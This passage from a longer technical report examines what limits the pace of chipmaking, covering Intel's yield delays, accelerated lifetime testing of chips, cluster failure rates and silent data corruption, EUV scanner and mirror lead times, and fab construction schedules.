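The best evidence that wafer runs limited Intel's pace comes from the last 18 months. In April 2018 Krzanich said Intel understood its yield problems and had defined fixes, but that the fixes would "take time to implement and qualify". If that was true, most of the diagnosis was done, and faster thinking would have saved little of the remaining time. Eighteen months is long enough for about four consecutive rounds with ordinary lots, or 12 with hot lots. But Krzanich had good reason to sound confident in front of investors, and Intel may have understood less than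 he claimed. Intel also spent some of that time increasing production, and might have moved faster if its 14-nanometre chips had been selling badly.

The case therefore only partly supports the claim that serial learning sets the pace. Wafer runs probably limited how fast Intel could fix the process it had chosen, but that choice largely determined how many problems there were to fix. An AI system would have been most useful in 2014, if Intel's managers had been willing to take its advice. Kelleher's later reforms suggest that the advice need not have been especially clever. From 2020, her teams assessed the risks of each new process in advance, prepared fallback plans and decided when to switch to them.

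## How long must chips be tested before their lifetime is known?

The standard lifetime test runs chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That is equivalent to about nine years of normal use at 55°C, but little more than one year at 85°C, which is probably closer to the temperature of a busy AI chip. A company making AI chips for its own data centres could start using them before the test ended, because it can replace chips that fail and write software that handles errors. Skipping the tests for wear that affects every chip would be much riskier.

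### How chips wear out

Chips have no moving parts, but heat, voltage and current slowly damage them in several ways:

- Insulator breakdown: a film about two nanometres thick separates a transistor's gate from the silicon it controls. The electric field creates defects in the film one at a time. When enough of them line up, current breaks through and the transistor fails.
- Transistor ageing: electric charge lodges in the insulator, so the transistor needs more voltage to switch and the circuit slows down.
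- Metal migration: the current in a wire pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens. International SEMATECH's *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* explains this as electrons passing on momentum to the metal. Mechanical stress left over from manufacturing can also move atoms, even without a current.
- Package fatigue: silicon, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up. Repeated heating and cooling bends the joints between them until they crack.

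Heat speeds up most of this damage in the same way that it speeds up the chemical reactions used to make the chip. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration from running a chip hotter than normal:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*stress)]

As before, *E* is the activation energy and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, the stress temperature is 125°C (398 K) and the normal operating temperature is 55°C (328 K), then *E*/*k* is about 8,120 and the difference between 1/328 and 1/398 is 0.000536. The acceleration is therefore exp(4.35), or about 78, so a thousand hours of testing is equivalent to 78,000 hours of normal use, or 8.9 years.

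The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Activation energy | Use at 55°C | Use at 85°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 8.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.0 eV | 57 years | 3.0 years |

A test of 1,000 hours at 125°C represents a longer period of use at normal temperatures. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025) gives 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, as a common lifetime target for consumer chips, though customers often accept seven years or even five. Using only heat to speed up aging, the test would have to last about six months to represent five years at 85°C.

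Each kind of damage to a chip has its own activation energy. Pecht (1993) criticised models that use one figure for the whole chip. JEDEC, the industry's main standards body, lists separate values in *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016). That edition is still current, but it is older than any nanosheet process in production, so the developer of a new node has to measure its own values.

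### What extra voltage adds

Raising the voltage can make the test represent many more years, at least for the insulator. The lifetime of a very thin insulator often falls with the 30th power of voltage or faster. With an exponent of 30, 5% more voltage makes the insulator fail about four times as fast, and 10% makes it fail 17 times as fast. For a chip used at 85°C, 1,000 hours at 125°C and 10% extra voltage would represent about 19 years of insulator life instead of 1.1.

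Running the chip at 10% more voltage would speed up metal migration in the wires by only about 10% to 20%. Migration depends on current, which rises roughly in line with voltage, and wire lifetime is usually inversely proportional to the current or its square.

Too much stress also gives misleading results. Extra voltage makes transistors leak more current, which heats the chip and increases the leakage further. A chip can burn out this way even though it would have lasted for years in normal use. According to JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), which defines the standard tests, storing chips at a very high temperature can create voids where two metals meet, while temperatures above 180°C can suppress the migration caused by mechanical stress. The first effect can make good chips fail the test, and the second can let bad chips pass.

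### Why 231 chips?

The 1,000-hour test uses 77 chips from each of three lots, and none of the 231 may fail. The lots must not be consecutive, so that the sample includes some of the normal variation in the fab. These details come from the 2018 edition of the JEDEC document, and JEDEC published a new edition in August 2025.

If a fraction *p* of all chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − *p*)²³¹. This is 10% when *p* = 1.0%. A developer that sees no failures can say with 90% confidence that at most about 1% of its chips would fail over the period the test represents. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that limit allows about 1,000 failures.

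If none of 77 chips fail a test, the share that would fail could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that no more than 0.1% would fail takes about 2,300 chips. Testing that many costs more but takes no longer, because the chips can age at the same time. For a single expensive product, JEDEC allows a third of the usual sample.

### Testing the process before the product

Chipmakers can gather much of the evidence about wear before they have a product to test. JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2014) describes two levels of tests for a new process. The first tests specially designed structures, such as single transistors and long wires, for wear. The second uses larger circuits to demonstrate that the process is reliable. The guidelines set no pass marks, so the chipmaker and its customers have to agree on what is good enough.

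A bare wire can withstand much harsher test conditions than a finished chip. At 300°C, migration with an activation energy of 0.9 electronvolts goes about 56,000 times as fast as at 85°C, so a test can reproduce ten years of wear in less than two hours. Real tests last days or weeks because engineers need to see wires fail, and most wires are made to last much longer than ten years. A chip has billions of wire segments, so the typical one must far outlast ten years for the weakest to reach ten.

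Accelerating the test this much makes the predicted lifetime sensitive to the activation energy. *Electromigration, TDDB and NBTI/PBTI* gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 electronvolts for copper. When engineers use a test at 300°C to predict lifetime at 85°C, the two ends of that range give answers that differ by a factor of about 130. They can narrow the range by testing at several temperatures at once.

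Gradual ageing is easier to predict from a short test. The increase in the voltage a transistor needs is often roughly proportional to the fifth root of time, so the first 100 hours of a test cause about 63% of the change seen after 1,000. Engineers, or an AI model, can fit a curve to the early measurements and end the test sooner. This works less well for insulator breakdown, which often gives little warning.

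The product test has to start later because JEDEC requires samples from the same site and process as the production chips, including packaging. If the test fails in its last week and the fix needs new wafers, another ordinary trip through the fab and another test take more than five months. This delay is a strong reason to find wear problems on test structures first. Once the process has passed, a similar new design needs samples from only one lot.

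### What could a developer skip for its own chips?

A developer that makes chips for its own data centres knows how hot they will run and can decide how long they need to last, while a developer that sells chips has to satisfy customers with many different uses.

Opinions differ on how long AI chips are worth running. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, based on figures in which an Nvidia H100 returned 137% in its second year and lost money by its fourth. But many operators keep chips longer. Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud kept its last P100s for nine years, and that the big cloud companies retired their old chips for reasons other than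 wear. A developer could still decide that three years is enough, but it would give up some useful computing.

Using heat alone, it takes 16 weeks at 125°C to show that chips would last three years at 85°C. Raising the voltage by 5% as well cuts this to less than four weeks for the insulator. A developer could also deploy the chips at the start of the test, since the test only has to stay ahead of the chips in use. If the test wears chips out ten times as fast as normal use, the test chips go through a year of wear in 37 days. If the chips would start failing after a year, the developer would find out about 11 months in advance and could lower the voltage or order replacements.

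The risk is that the fab keeps making flawed chips until the test reveals the problem. With a cycle time of 120 days, it also has nearly four months of unfinished wafers, some already past the step that needs fixing. Chipmakers already take some of this risk. TSMC, for example, was still qualifying N2's reliability in the year it started volume production, so the schedule may already leave out part of the six weeks.

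The other tests offer different savings:

| Test | Standard length | Option for a developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on test structures | Days to weeks | Keep, and run during development |
| Early failures | 48–168 hours | Keep, on many more chips |
| Hot operation | 1,000 hours | Finish while chips are in use |
| Cool operation | 1,000 hours | Replace with transistor measurements |
| Hot storage | 1,000 hours | Finish while chips are in use |
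| Damp heat | 96–264 hours, or 1,000 in a milder form | Shorten if the data centre controls humidity |
| Temperature cycling | 500–2,300 cycles | Keep, but match it to real use |
| Static discharge and current surges | Probably a few days | Keep |
| Errors from radiation | At least 1 million chip-hours, or a beam test | Measure on chips in use |

The cool test checks for a form of transistor ageing, caused by fast-moving electrons, that can be worse at low temperatures. JEDEC already accepts measurements on test structures in place of this test. A first batch of 10,000 deployed chips would provide a million chip-hours of data on radiation errors in just over four days.

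Temperature cycling tests are harder to shorten. JEDEC allows a choice between 2,300 swings of 100 degrees, 700 of 180 degrees and 500 of 215 degrees. These options fit a rule that the damage from each swing grows with the square of its size. Suppose a chip's temperature changes by 40 degrees ten times a day as jobs start and stop. Over three years, that makes about 11,000 swings, equivalent to about 1,750 swings of 100 degrees. Testing for this at two cycles an hour takes about five weeks, so planning for a short service life saves little time. Larger swings would make the test faster, but JEDEC warns that they may not suit flip-chip packages with organic bases, a common type for large processors.

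Early failures need more testing than the standard operating test provides. To show with only 60% confidence that fewer than 100 chips in a million fail early, a developer has to test about 9,200 chips without a failure. That would be expensive for a company that sells its chips, but a data-centre owner can test its first 10,000 chips by using them for work that it can redo if a chip fails.

### How many failures can a cluster tolerate?

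Large clusters already have frequent failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B language model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The 504-GPU cluster studied in the paper had 17 failures in 55 days, a similar rate per GPU. The paper also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

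Zeoli points out that people get a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's figures by counting interruptions as dead chips. Far fewer chips than that need replacing. On Delta, an American academic cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure works out to just two cards, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. These rates clearly don't all measure the same thing.

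Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026). Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. *Leto* also cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

Spare machines limit the time lost to failures. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's AI chips spent 93% of their time making useful progress while training Gemini 2.5, despite failures. A cluster of Google's newer Ironwood chips has 144 blocks of chips and can run four large jobs while keeping 16 blocks in reserve.

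But if a shortened test missed enough faults to double that 7% loss, the developer would lose about another 11 weeks of computing over three years, more than the six weeks it would gain by skipping the test.

### Errors that no alarm reports

A defective chip can also give wrong answers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres turn out to be defective over their lifetimes, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 in every million chips cause silent errors.

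The 1,000-hour test would probably miss most of these defects. Even if the test revealed every defect, a sample of 231 chips would pass 31% of the time if 0.5% of chips were defective, and 79% of the time if 0.1% were. On one server platform, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that caused silent errors. 25% failed before deployment, and 40% first failed after about a year in use. The researchers blame cumulative wear, citing the vendor's finding that heavy computation had gradually changed the resistance of some circuits. Mitra and colleagues attribute failures in the field mainly to manufacturing defects, some of which get worse with use, rather than to normal ageing at the end of a chip's life. Both explanations could be right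 if wear slowly worsens a manufacturing defect. But 40% of 23 is only about nine GPUs, too few to show how common late failures are.

At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many errors appear only with particular operations and data. Zheng and colleagues instead rerun the same training steps on different chips and compare the results bit by bit. They report handling 40 incidents this way and cutting diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

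Other companies also keep testing chips after deployment. Meta (2025) describes one system that checks its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and another that runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Software can also look for errors during training. In *TrainSDC* (2026), such checks caught 71% of the faults that researchers injected into one small language model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

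Meta warns that undetected errors can corrupt training, which can then appear to progress for weeks or months without real improvement. A longer qualification test on a few hundred chips would do little to prevent this. A developer that runs its own chips can find more defects by continually checking all of them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta cut the training-failure rate of AMD's MI350X to less than half its peak by fixing problems that appeared at scale, including silent errors.

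### When every chip has the same weakness

Spare machines help when a few chips fail at different times, but much less when all the chips share a weakness, as Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors did. Intel made these on a refined version of its 10-nanometre process, which had already been in volume production for years.

Owners of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors reported crashes that became more frequent over time. *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* (Hannaford) traces the problem to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core, which aged too fast at high voltage and temperature. Intel identified four causes of this stress, including motherboard settings and its own control software, which requested too much voltage. Intel took more than half a year to find the root cause, according to heise online's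 *Defective Raptor Lake CPUs*.

Intel released software fixes in June and August 2024, and later a third that covered voltage requests when the processor was idle or lightly loaded. The August fix limited requests above 1.55 volts, but Intel described it as preventive, for processors that weren't yet unstable. Customers with damaged processors needed replacements. One customer commented under Hannaford's announcement that Intel's diagnostic tool had passed a processor with two faulty cores.

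Intel hasn't published its original test results, so it's unclear whether a longer test would have found the weakness. The test voltage may have mattered more than the test's length. Under the power law used earlier, running 10% above the assumed voltage would use up ten years of insulator life in about seven months. Even a very long test at the wrong voltage could have missed such a problem.

A data-centre developer would have some advantages over Intel. It controls the motherboards, cooling and software, and could record the voltage of every chip and lower it across the fleet within days. But it might rely on a single chip design. If 100,000 chips that cost $10,000 each wore out after 18 months instead of three years, the developer would lose half the service life of $1 billion of hardware.

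## How long does it take to obtain a chipmaking machine and make it ready?

A chipmaker that ordered an EUV scanner in late 2026, without a reserved place in the queue, would probably receive it in 2028 or 2029 and need another four to eight months to get it into production. With no queue and the mirrors already made, building and preparing the machine would take roughly 8 to 13 months. Most process development doesn't have to wait for a new machine, because it can use ones the company already owns. But if a process depends on a new class of machine, the wait can be much longer, as with the latest class, which took about ten years.

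### The queue

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard (low-NA) scanners at around 65 machines in 2026. It plans 30% more for 2027, or about 85, and is looking into another 30% for 2028, or about 110. In April it had planned on 60 machines in 2026, up 25% from 2025, and 80 in 2027, according to RTÉ. That implies about 48 machines in 2025, so output would more than double by 2028 if both increases happen.

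Demand has grown even faster. ASML was almost fully booked for 2027 by July. In October it said its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. Niederste-Berg, in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029*, reports that EUV machines are sold out through 2028.

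A customer with enough influence can jump the queue. Elon Musk, for example, said in October that ASML and other suppliers had expedited shipments to his planned Terafab factory (Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). As with hot lots, this mostly makes other customers wait longer.

The shortage limits output much more than development. If a process has 25 EUV layers, as TSMC's N3B did, and a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour, a development line that starts 2,000 wafers a month needs 250 hours of exposure, about a third of one scanner's time. Under the same assumptions, a volume fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs at least nine scanners. A large chipmaker can therefore move a scanner from production to development, an option that a newcomer with no production scanners lacks.

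### Why the mirrors take so long

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to focus it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss makes all of these mirrors. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build.

Zeiss grinds and polishes each mirror, measures its shape, corrects it with an ion beam and measures again, in a repeating loop (Van Gerven, 2023, *Manufacturing high-NA mirrors required a tour de force in metrology*). It then coats the mirror with more than 100 layers, each at most a few nanometres thick. Peter Kürz, who led the development of the newest optics, said in 2020 that one of the latest mirrors took more than a year to make (World of Photonics, *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*). For EUV mirrors in general, Zeiss says only that production takes "months".

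Kürz said that if a mirror were as big as Germany, its largest error would be 0.1 millimetres. On a mirror a metre wide, that is about a tenth of a nanometre. The number of rounds needed to get there depends on how much of the error each round removes:

rounds = ln(starting error / final error) / ln(reduction per round)

Suppose polishing has to reduce an error from 100 nanometres to 0.1. If each round halves the error, this takes ten rounds. If a better model of how the tool removes glass lets each round cut the error to a quarter, it takes five. AI could plausibly help improve that model, but nobody can correct an error that the measuring machine can't detect.

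In each round, engineers must wait for the mirror's temperature to settle before they can measure it accurately. Polishing warms the glass, which conducts heat poorly and in a vacuum can lose it only by radiation, so a thick mirror may need hours or even a day. Over ten rounds, these waits add up to ten days at most. The rest of the year must come from polishing, measuring and coating, from queues between these steps, or from many more than ten rounds.

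Zeiss can increase its mirror output by adding polishing and measuring machines, even if each mirror takes just as long to make. A low-NA scanner has six mirrors in its projection optics, so 65 scanners a year need 390. If each mirror took nine months to make, Zeiss would have about 290 in progress at once, and about 500 for 110 scanners a year. But the extra machines need space, and James (2026) reports in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that the first new building in Zeiss's current expansion opened four years after groundbreaking. More engineering talent in 2026 would therefore do little to increase the supply of mirrors in 2027.

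### Assembly, shipping and installation

A few quarters before July 2026, ASML needed about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV scanner. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said it was aiming for 15 to 16 weeks (TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). ASML is shortening the time partly by testing less, which Dassen said was possible without lowering quality. So some of the 22 weeks was precautionary testing that wasn't physically necessary, although a fault that ASML misses will take longer to fix at the customer's fab.

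By Little's law, building 65 scanners a year at 22 weeks each occupies about 28 assembly places. With a build time of 15.5 weeks, the same places could produce 92 scanners a year, enough for the 2027 target. At that pace, the 110 under study for 2028 would need about 33 places. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said both increases would fit into existing cleanrooms (Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)).

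According to TNW, ASML is reorganising its cleanrooms to use all the space for production instead of R&D. ASML warns investors that putting production first may hold back new products. Building more scanners now could therefore delay the next type.

ASML usually assembles the whole scanner in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and rebuilds it at the customer's fab. To save time, it skipped part of this process for the first scanner of its newest class, High-NA, and sent pre-tested modules straight to Intel in Oregon (Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*). Intel says the machine weighed more than 150 tonnes and travelled in over 250 crates, by cargo plane and then on 20 trucks. ASML has recently begun sending some machines by sea, which takes a month or two to reach Asia instead of days, though customers in a hurry can pay for air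 freight.

Intel received that scanner in December 2023 and had assembled it by 18 April 2024, according to All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*. Calibration followed. The job took 250 engineers from the two companies (Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*). An established low-NA model should take less time, probably three or four months.

ASML also offers "fast shipments", in which it delivers a scanner before finishing the final tests and completes them at the customer's site. The scanner leaves ASML's cleanroom sooner, but it starts processing wafers sooner only if the remaining tests can overlap with installation.

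### Qualification and matching

Before an assembled scanner can be used in production, engineers have to adjust its focus, dose and alignment by exposing wafers, measuring the result and correcting the settings. They then have to match it to the fab's other scanners, because a batch of wafers may go to a different scanner for each layer. If one scanner stretches the pattern slightly more than another, the layers won't line up.

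Checking that two scanners match takes days or weeks, because scanners drift and engineers have to repeat the measurements to see whether the match holds. A single round of measurements is shorter. Suppose engineers want to detect a difference of 0.1 nanometres in average line width between two scanners, when line width varies by 0.3 nanometres from wafer to wafer. They need about 140 wafers from each machine. A scanner exposes that many in under an hour, and measuring them at five minutes each takes about 12 hours.

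Only finished chips can show that the new machine doesn't lower yield. If the machine is used for an early layer in a 120-day flow, that evidence arrives more than three months later. Fabs can avoid most of this delay by sending a few lots through the new machine and the rest through proven ones until the results arrive.

These are approximate times for a low-NA scanner. The figures for installation and qualification are estimates, and vary a lot between fabs.

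| Stage | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a production slot | One to two years or more | Priority over other customers |
| Making the mirrors | Months, mostly during the wait | Stocks of mirrors, fewer polishing rounds |
| Assembly and testing at ASML | 5 months, falling to 3.5 | Less testing, better scheduling |
| Shipping | Days by air, a month or two by sea | Money |
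| Installation | 3–5 months | More crews, pre-tested modules |
| Calibration, qualification and matching | 1–3 months | Fewer rounds, starting with a few lots |

The building can also cause delays. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* notes that ASML expected to ship more of its 2026 machines in the second half of the year, partly because customers' cleanrooms weren't ready. heise's *Lithography systems* says that chips from a new line reach the shops more than a year after the scanner is delivered. That time includes installing the other machines and running the wafers.

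AI should be able to help with calibration, since choosing the next adjustment from a set of measurements is mostly a prediction problem, but there is still little public evidence that it does. ASML's *Financial performance* describes using AI to sequence production phases and diagnose machines in the field. ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in 2025, partly in the hope of bringing products to market faster. Neither shows that AI has shortened the time it takes to install or match machines. The best-documented time savings so far come from cutting tests and shipping modules directly, which don't require AI.

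### Which machines are scarcest?

EUV scanners are almost certainly the scarcest major machines in 2026. They have one supplier, which depends on one supplier of mirrors. Immersion scanners, which print the less demanding layers with 193-nanometre light, are probably the next scarcest. ASML can make about 130 of them in 2026 and plans the same 30% increases, but its Japanese rival Nikon also sells them.

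Etching and deposition machines are easier to obtain. They are much smaller, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron all compete to sell them. As a rough guide, a chipmaker waits six months to a year for one in normal times and can install it in weeks, but during the shortage of 2021 and 2022 some orders took well over a year. The benefit of this competition is limited because engineers who have developed a recipe on one company's etcher would have to redo much of the work to use another's.

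Measuring machines are somewhere in between, because a few companies dominate the market and the most sensitive machines also need special optics. Dassen said in July that chipmakers were adopting ASML's optical and electron-beam measuring machines faster because advanced processes need more checking. That indicates strong demand, but not necessarily a shortage.

The scarcest machine on a development line may be a different one, such as the only furnace approved for a new material. Supreme, a 1990s memory maker, lost time this way.

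### Using or modifying existing machines

When a new process runs on installed machines, equipment lead times add almost nothing to its development time. TSMC designed A14 to work without High-NA scanners, so its lithography can run on installed machines. The main exception is a new material that could contaminate other wafers, because the fab may need a separate machine for it.

Some processes need a modified machine. A new gas line or chamber part may take a few weeks or months to make and fit, and the fab then has to qualify the machine again. Larger changes can take years, even when most of the machine stays the same. For example, ASML, TSMC and Samsung are working on 12-inch masks for EUV scanners, twice the width of today's. Nieuws.nl's *ASML werkt met TSMC en Samsung aan productievere EUV* (2026) reports a trial planned for 2031 and use from 2033. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for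 High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the expected productivity gain at 40%. Mask shops will also need new machines to write, inspect and handle the larger plates.

ASML can deliver other improvements sooner. Its current low-NA model handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model. Because ASML will sell almost only the newer, faster models in 2027, Dassen expects 30% more machines to add about 45% more wafer capacity. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades for scanners already in their fabs, which avoids the queue for a new machine.

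### High-NA, a new class of machine

NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. A wider cone prints finer lines:

smallest line spacing = 2 × k₁ × wavelength / NA

The factor k₁ describes how close the process gets to the optical limit. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k₁ at 0.3, a low-NA scanner with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines 25 nanometres apart, and a High-NA scanner with an aperture of 0.55 can print them 15 nanometres apart. High-NA's wider cone of light needs much larger mirrors, which no existing machine could measure. Zeiss and ASML had to develop a measuring machine, which weighs 150 tonnes and has vacuum chambers five metres across, at the same time as the scanner (Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*).

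| Date | Progress on High-NA |
|---|---|
| About 2016 | ASML's main development effort begins |
| 2018 | Intel orders the first machine |
| June 2021 | Mirrors approach the required accuracy |
| June 2022 | First mirrors meet the final specification |
| December 2023 | First machine goes to Intel |
| April 2024 | Intel finishes assembling it and starts calibration |
| End of 2025 | Customers have run more than 400,000 wafers |
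| July 2026 | Intel announces the first high-volume logic chips made with it |

The starting date comes from Fouquet's remark in the 2025 annual report that the second-generation machine had taken almost ten years of work. Clarke's *Intel video shows high-NA EUV lithography machine installation* gives the date of Intel's order. The mirror dates come from Zeiss presentations by Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) and Bihr (2022).

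The machine therefore took seven or eight years to go from the start of development to the first delivery, and another two and a half to reach production. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses it for certain layers of 18A that low-NA scanners can also print, with matching yields. Intel could thus learn about the machine without the risk that a problem with it would stop 18A.

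The first generation of EUV took even longer. ASML and Zeiss decided to build a prototype in 1999 and exposed the first wafers in 2006, and chipmakers started volume production in 2018. The light source was a big obstacle. Kürz said chipmakers needed at least 125 wafers an hour for EUV to pay off, and in 2014 they were getting ten. High-NA could build on the light source ASML had already made to work, which probably explains much of why it took ten years instead of 19.

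After delivery, the scanners must have spent most of their time on something other than exposing wafers, such as calibration, repairs or waiting for engineers to decide what to try. Customers had exposed 400,000 wafers by the end of 2025, which one scanner running at 150 wafers an hour could do in less than four months. By then they had several scanners and had used the first for about 20 months. ASML (2025) had reported 300,000 wafers in October, so roughly a quarter of the total came in the last few months of the year. Better diagnosis could have made the early months more productive.

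AI could have saved more time during the design, but much of the rest was physical work that had to happen in order. Zeiss needed the measuring machine before it could finish accurate mirrors, and ASML needed the mirrors before it could finish a scanner. As a rough guess, building the measuring machine and mirror factory would take two to three years, making the first mirrors a little over a year, assembling and installing the scanner about a year, and proving it in production another year. The total would be five or six years even if the design were ready and correct on the first day.

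## How long does it take to build a fab?

A new fab typically takes two to four years to build, and the fastest well-documented cases took about 20 months. Established chipmakers rarely have to wait for one when they develop a new node, because they do that work in research fabs they already own. They need new buildings mainly to expand output. A newcomer needs a fab before it can run its first wafer, unless it can use someone else's.

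### What has to happen in order

A large fab has a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres, roughly six football pitches, with some 2,000 machines in it. Each machine needs about 50 connections to gas, water, power and exhaust, or about 100,000 in all. Semiconductor Digest took these figures from a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a four-storey fab with the cleanroom on one level and three other levels that support it.

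According to the industry association SEMI, builders first put up and enclose the structure, then fit the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and finally install and connect the machines. The table also includes the stages before and after these.

| Stage | Typical time | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 5–18 months | A site |
| Foundations, structure and main utilities | 12–18 months | Permits |
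| Cleanroom fit-out, with pipes and cables to the machines | 6–12 months | An enclosed building |
| Machine installation and qualification | 6–12 months | A clean floor with working utilities |
| First finished wafers | 1–4 months | At least one working machine of each type |
| Ramp to volume output | 6–12 months | A process with acceptable yield |

The times for the three building stages come from *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning* (Quinn, 2026), a software vendor's page, so they are only a rough guide. The times for the last two stages are estimates.

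Done one after another, the first four stages would take two and a half to five years, but builders shorten this by overlapping them. They can build the water plant and the electrical substation while they pour the fab's foundations, and finish the cleanroom in sections, so that crews can move machines into one section while others are still fitting ceilings in another. Engineers can start short-loop runs as soon as the few machines they need are working. A full-flow run can't start until at least one machine of each type is working, but it doesn't require the duplicates that a volume fab needs.

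The contractor JE Dunn plans fab construction backwards from the installation of the machines (*Closing the Loop*). The list of machines determines where the pipes run and how much weight each part of the floor carries, so a late change to the list can mean tearing out finished work. This is a problem for a new process, because its engineers may still be changing steps while the builders are laying pipes.

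Getting power to a fab can take longer than constructing the building. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. In recent years, American buyers have often waited two years or more for large transformers, so a company that orders them only when construction starts could finish the building before it has the power to run it.

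### Do concrete, vibration and clean air hold things up?

People sometimes cite these three as physical limits on how fast anyone could build a fab, but all of them take much less than the years needed to build one.

Engineers conventionally test concrete's strength 28 days after pouring, which may be where the idea of a month-long wait comes from. Ordinary concrete reaches about two-thirds of its 28-day strength in a week, and special mixes reach that level in a day or two, so crews build the next floor long before day 28. If each floor of a four-storey fab needed a week to cure, curing would add a month in total. The actual delay is probably shorter, because crews pour a large floor in sections and can work on one while another hardens.

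Concrete dries more slowly than it cures. A common rule of thumb is a month of drying for every 2.5 centimetres of thickness, so a 30-centimetre slab would need about a year before it could take an ordinary floor coating. Builders avoid that wait by sealing the surface with a primer that tolerates moisture.

Floor vibration of even a few micrometres a second can blur the image in a scanner or electron microscope. Structure magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* lists the usual design remedies, such as stiffer floors, pipes on springs and heavy equipment in a separate building. Measuring the vibration takes a few days to a few weeks and can mostly run alongside other work, so it delays the fab only if the floor fails the test, though that delay can be serious. Vibration also limits how much builders can overlap stages, since driving piles for the next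 phase can disturb machines already running next door.

Cleanroom certification is on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project, because machines can't move into a dirty room. The particle measurements are quick. For large rooms, the international standard works out to 27 measuring points per 1,000 square metres, or 1,080 for a fab of this size. At five minutes per point, ten people with particle counters could finish in about nine hours. Cleaning the room, flushing it with filtered air and checking thousands of filters for leaks probably takes several weeks, though builders can hand over the room section by section.

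Together these steps might add one or two months that more workers couldn't remove.

### How much does the country matter?

VerWey compared the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or a little over 22 months.

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | |
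| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | 642 days (21 months) |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days (23 months) | |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | 675 days (22 months) |
| Americas | 736 days (24 months) | 918 days (30 months), US only |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose by 38% from the 1990s to the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. The two trends may be related, because builders get less practice when they build fewer fabs. Fabs have also become more complicated, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Taiwan's average rose by only 5% over the same period.

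Size made little difference to how long a fab took to build. The regional averages for fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month were between 655 and 731 days, close to the overall average. A bigger fab needs more concrete and more machines, but more crews can work on it at once.

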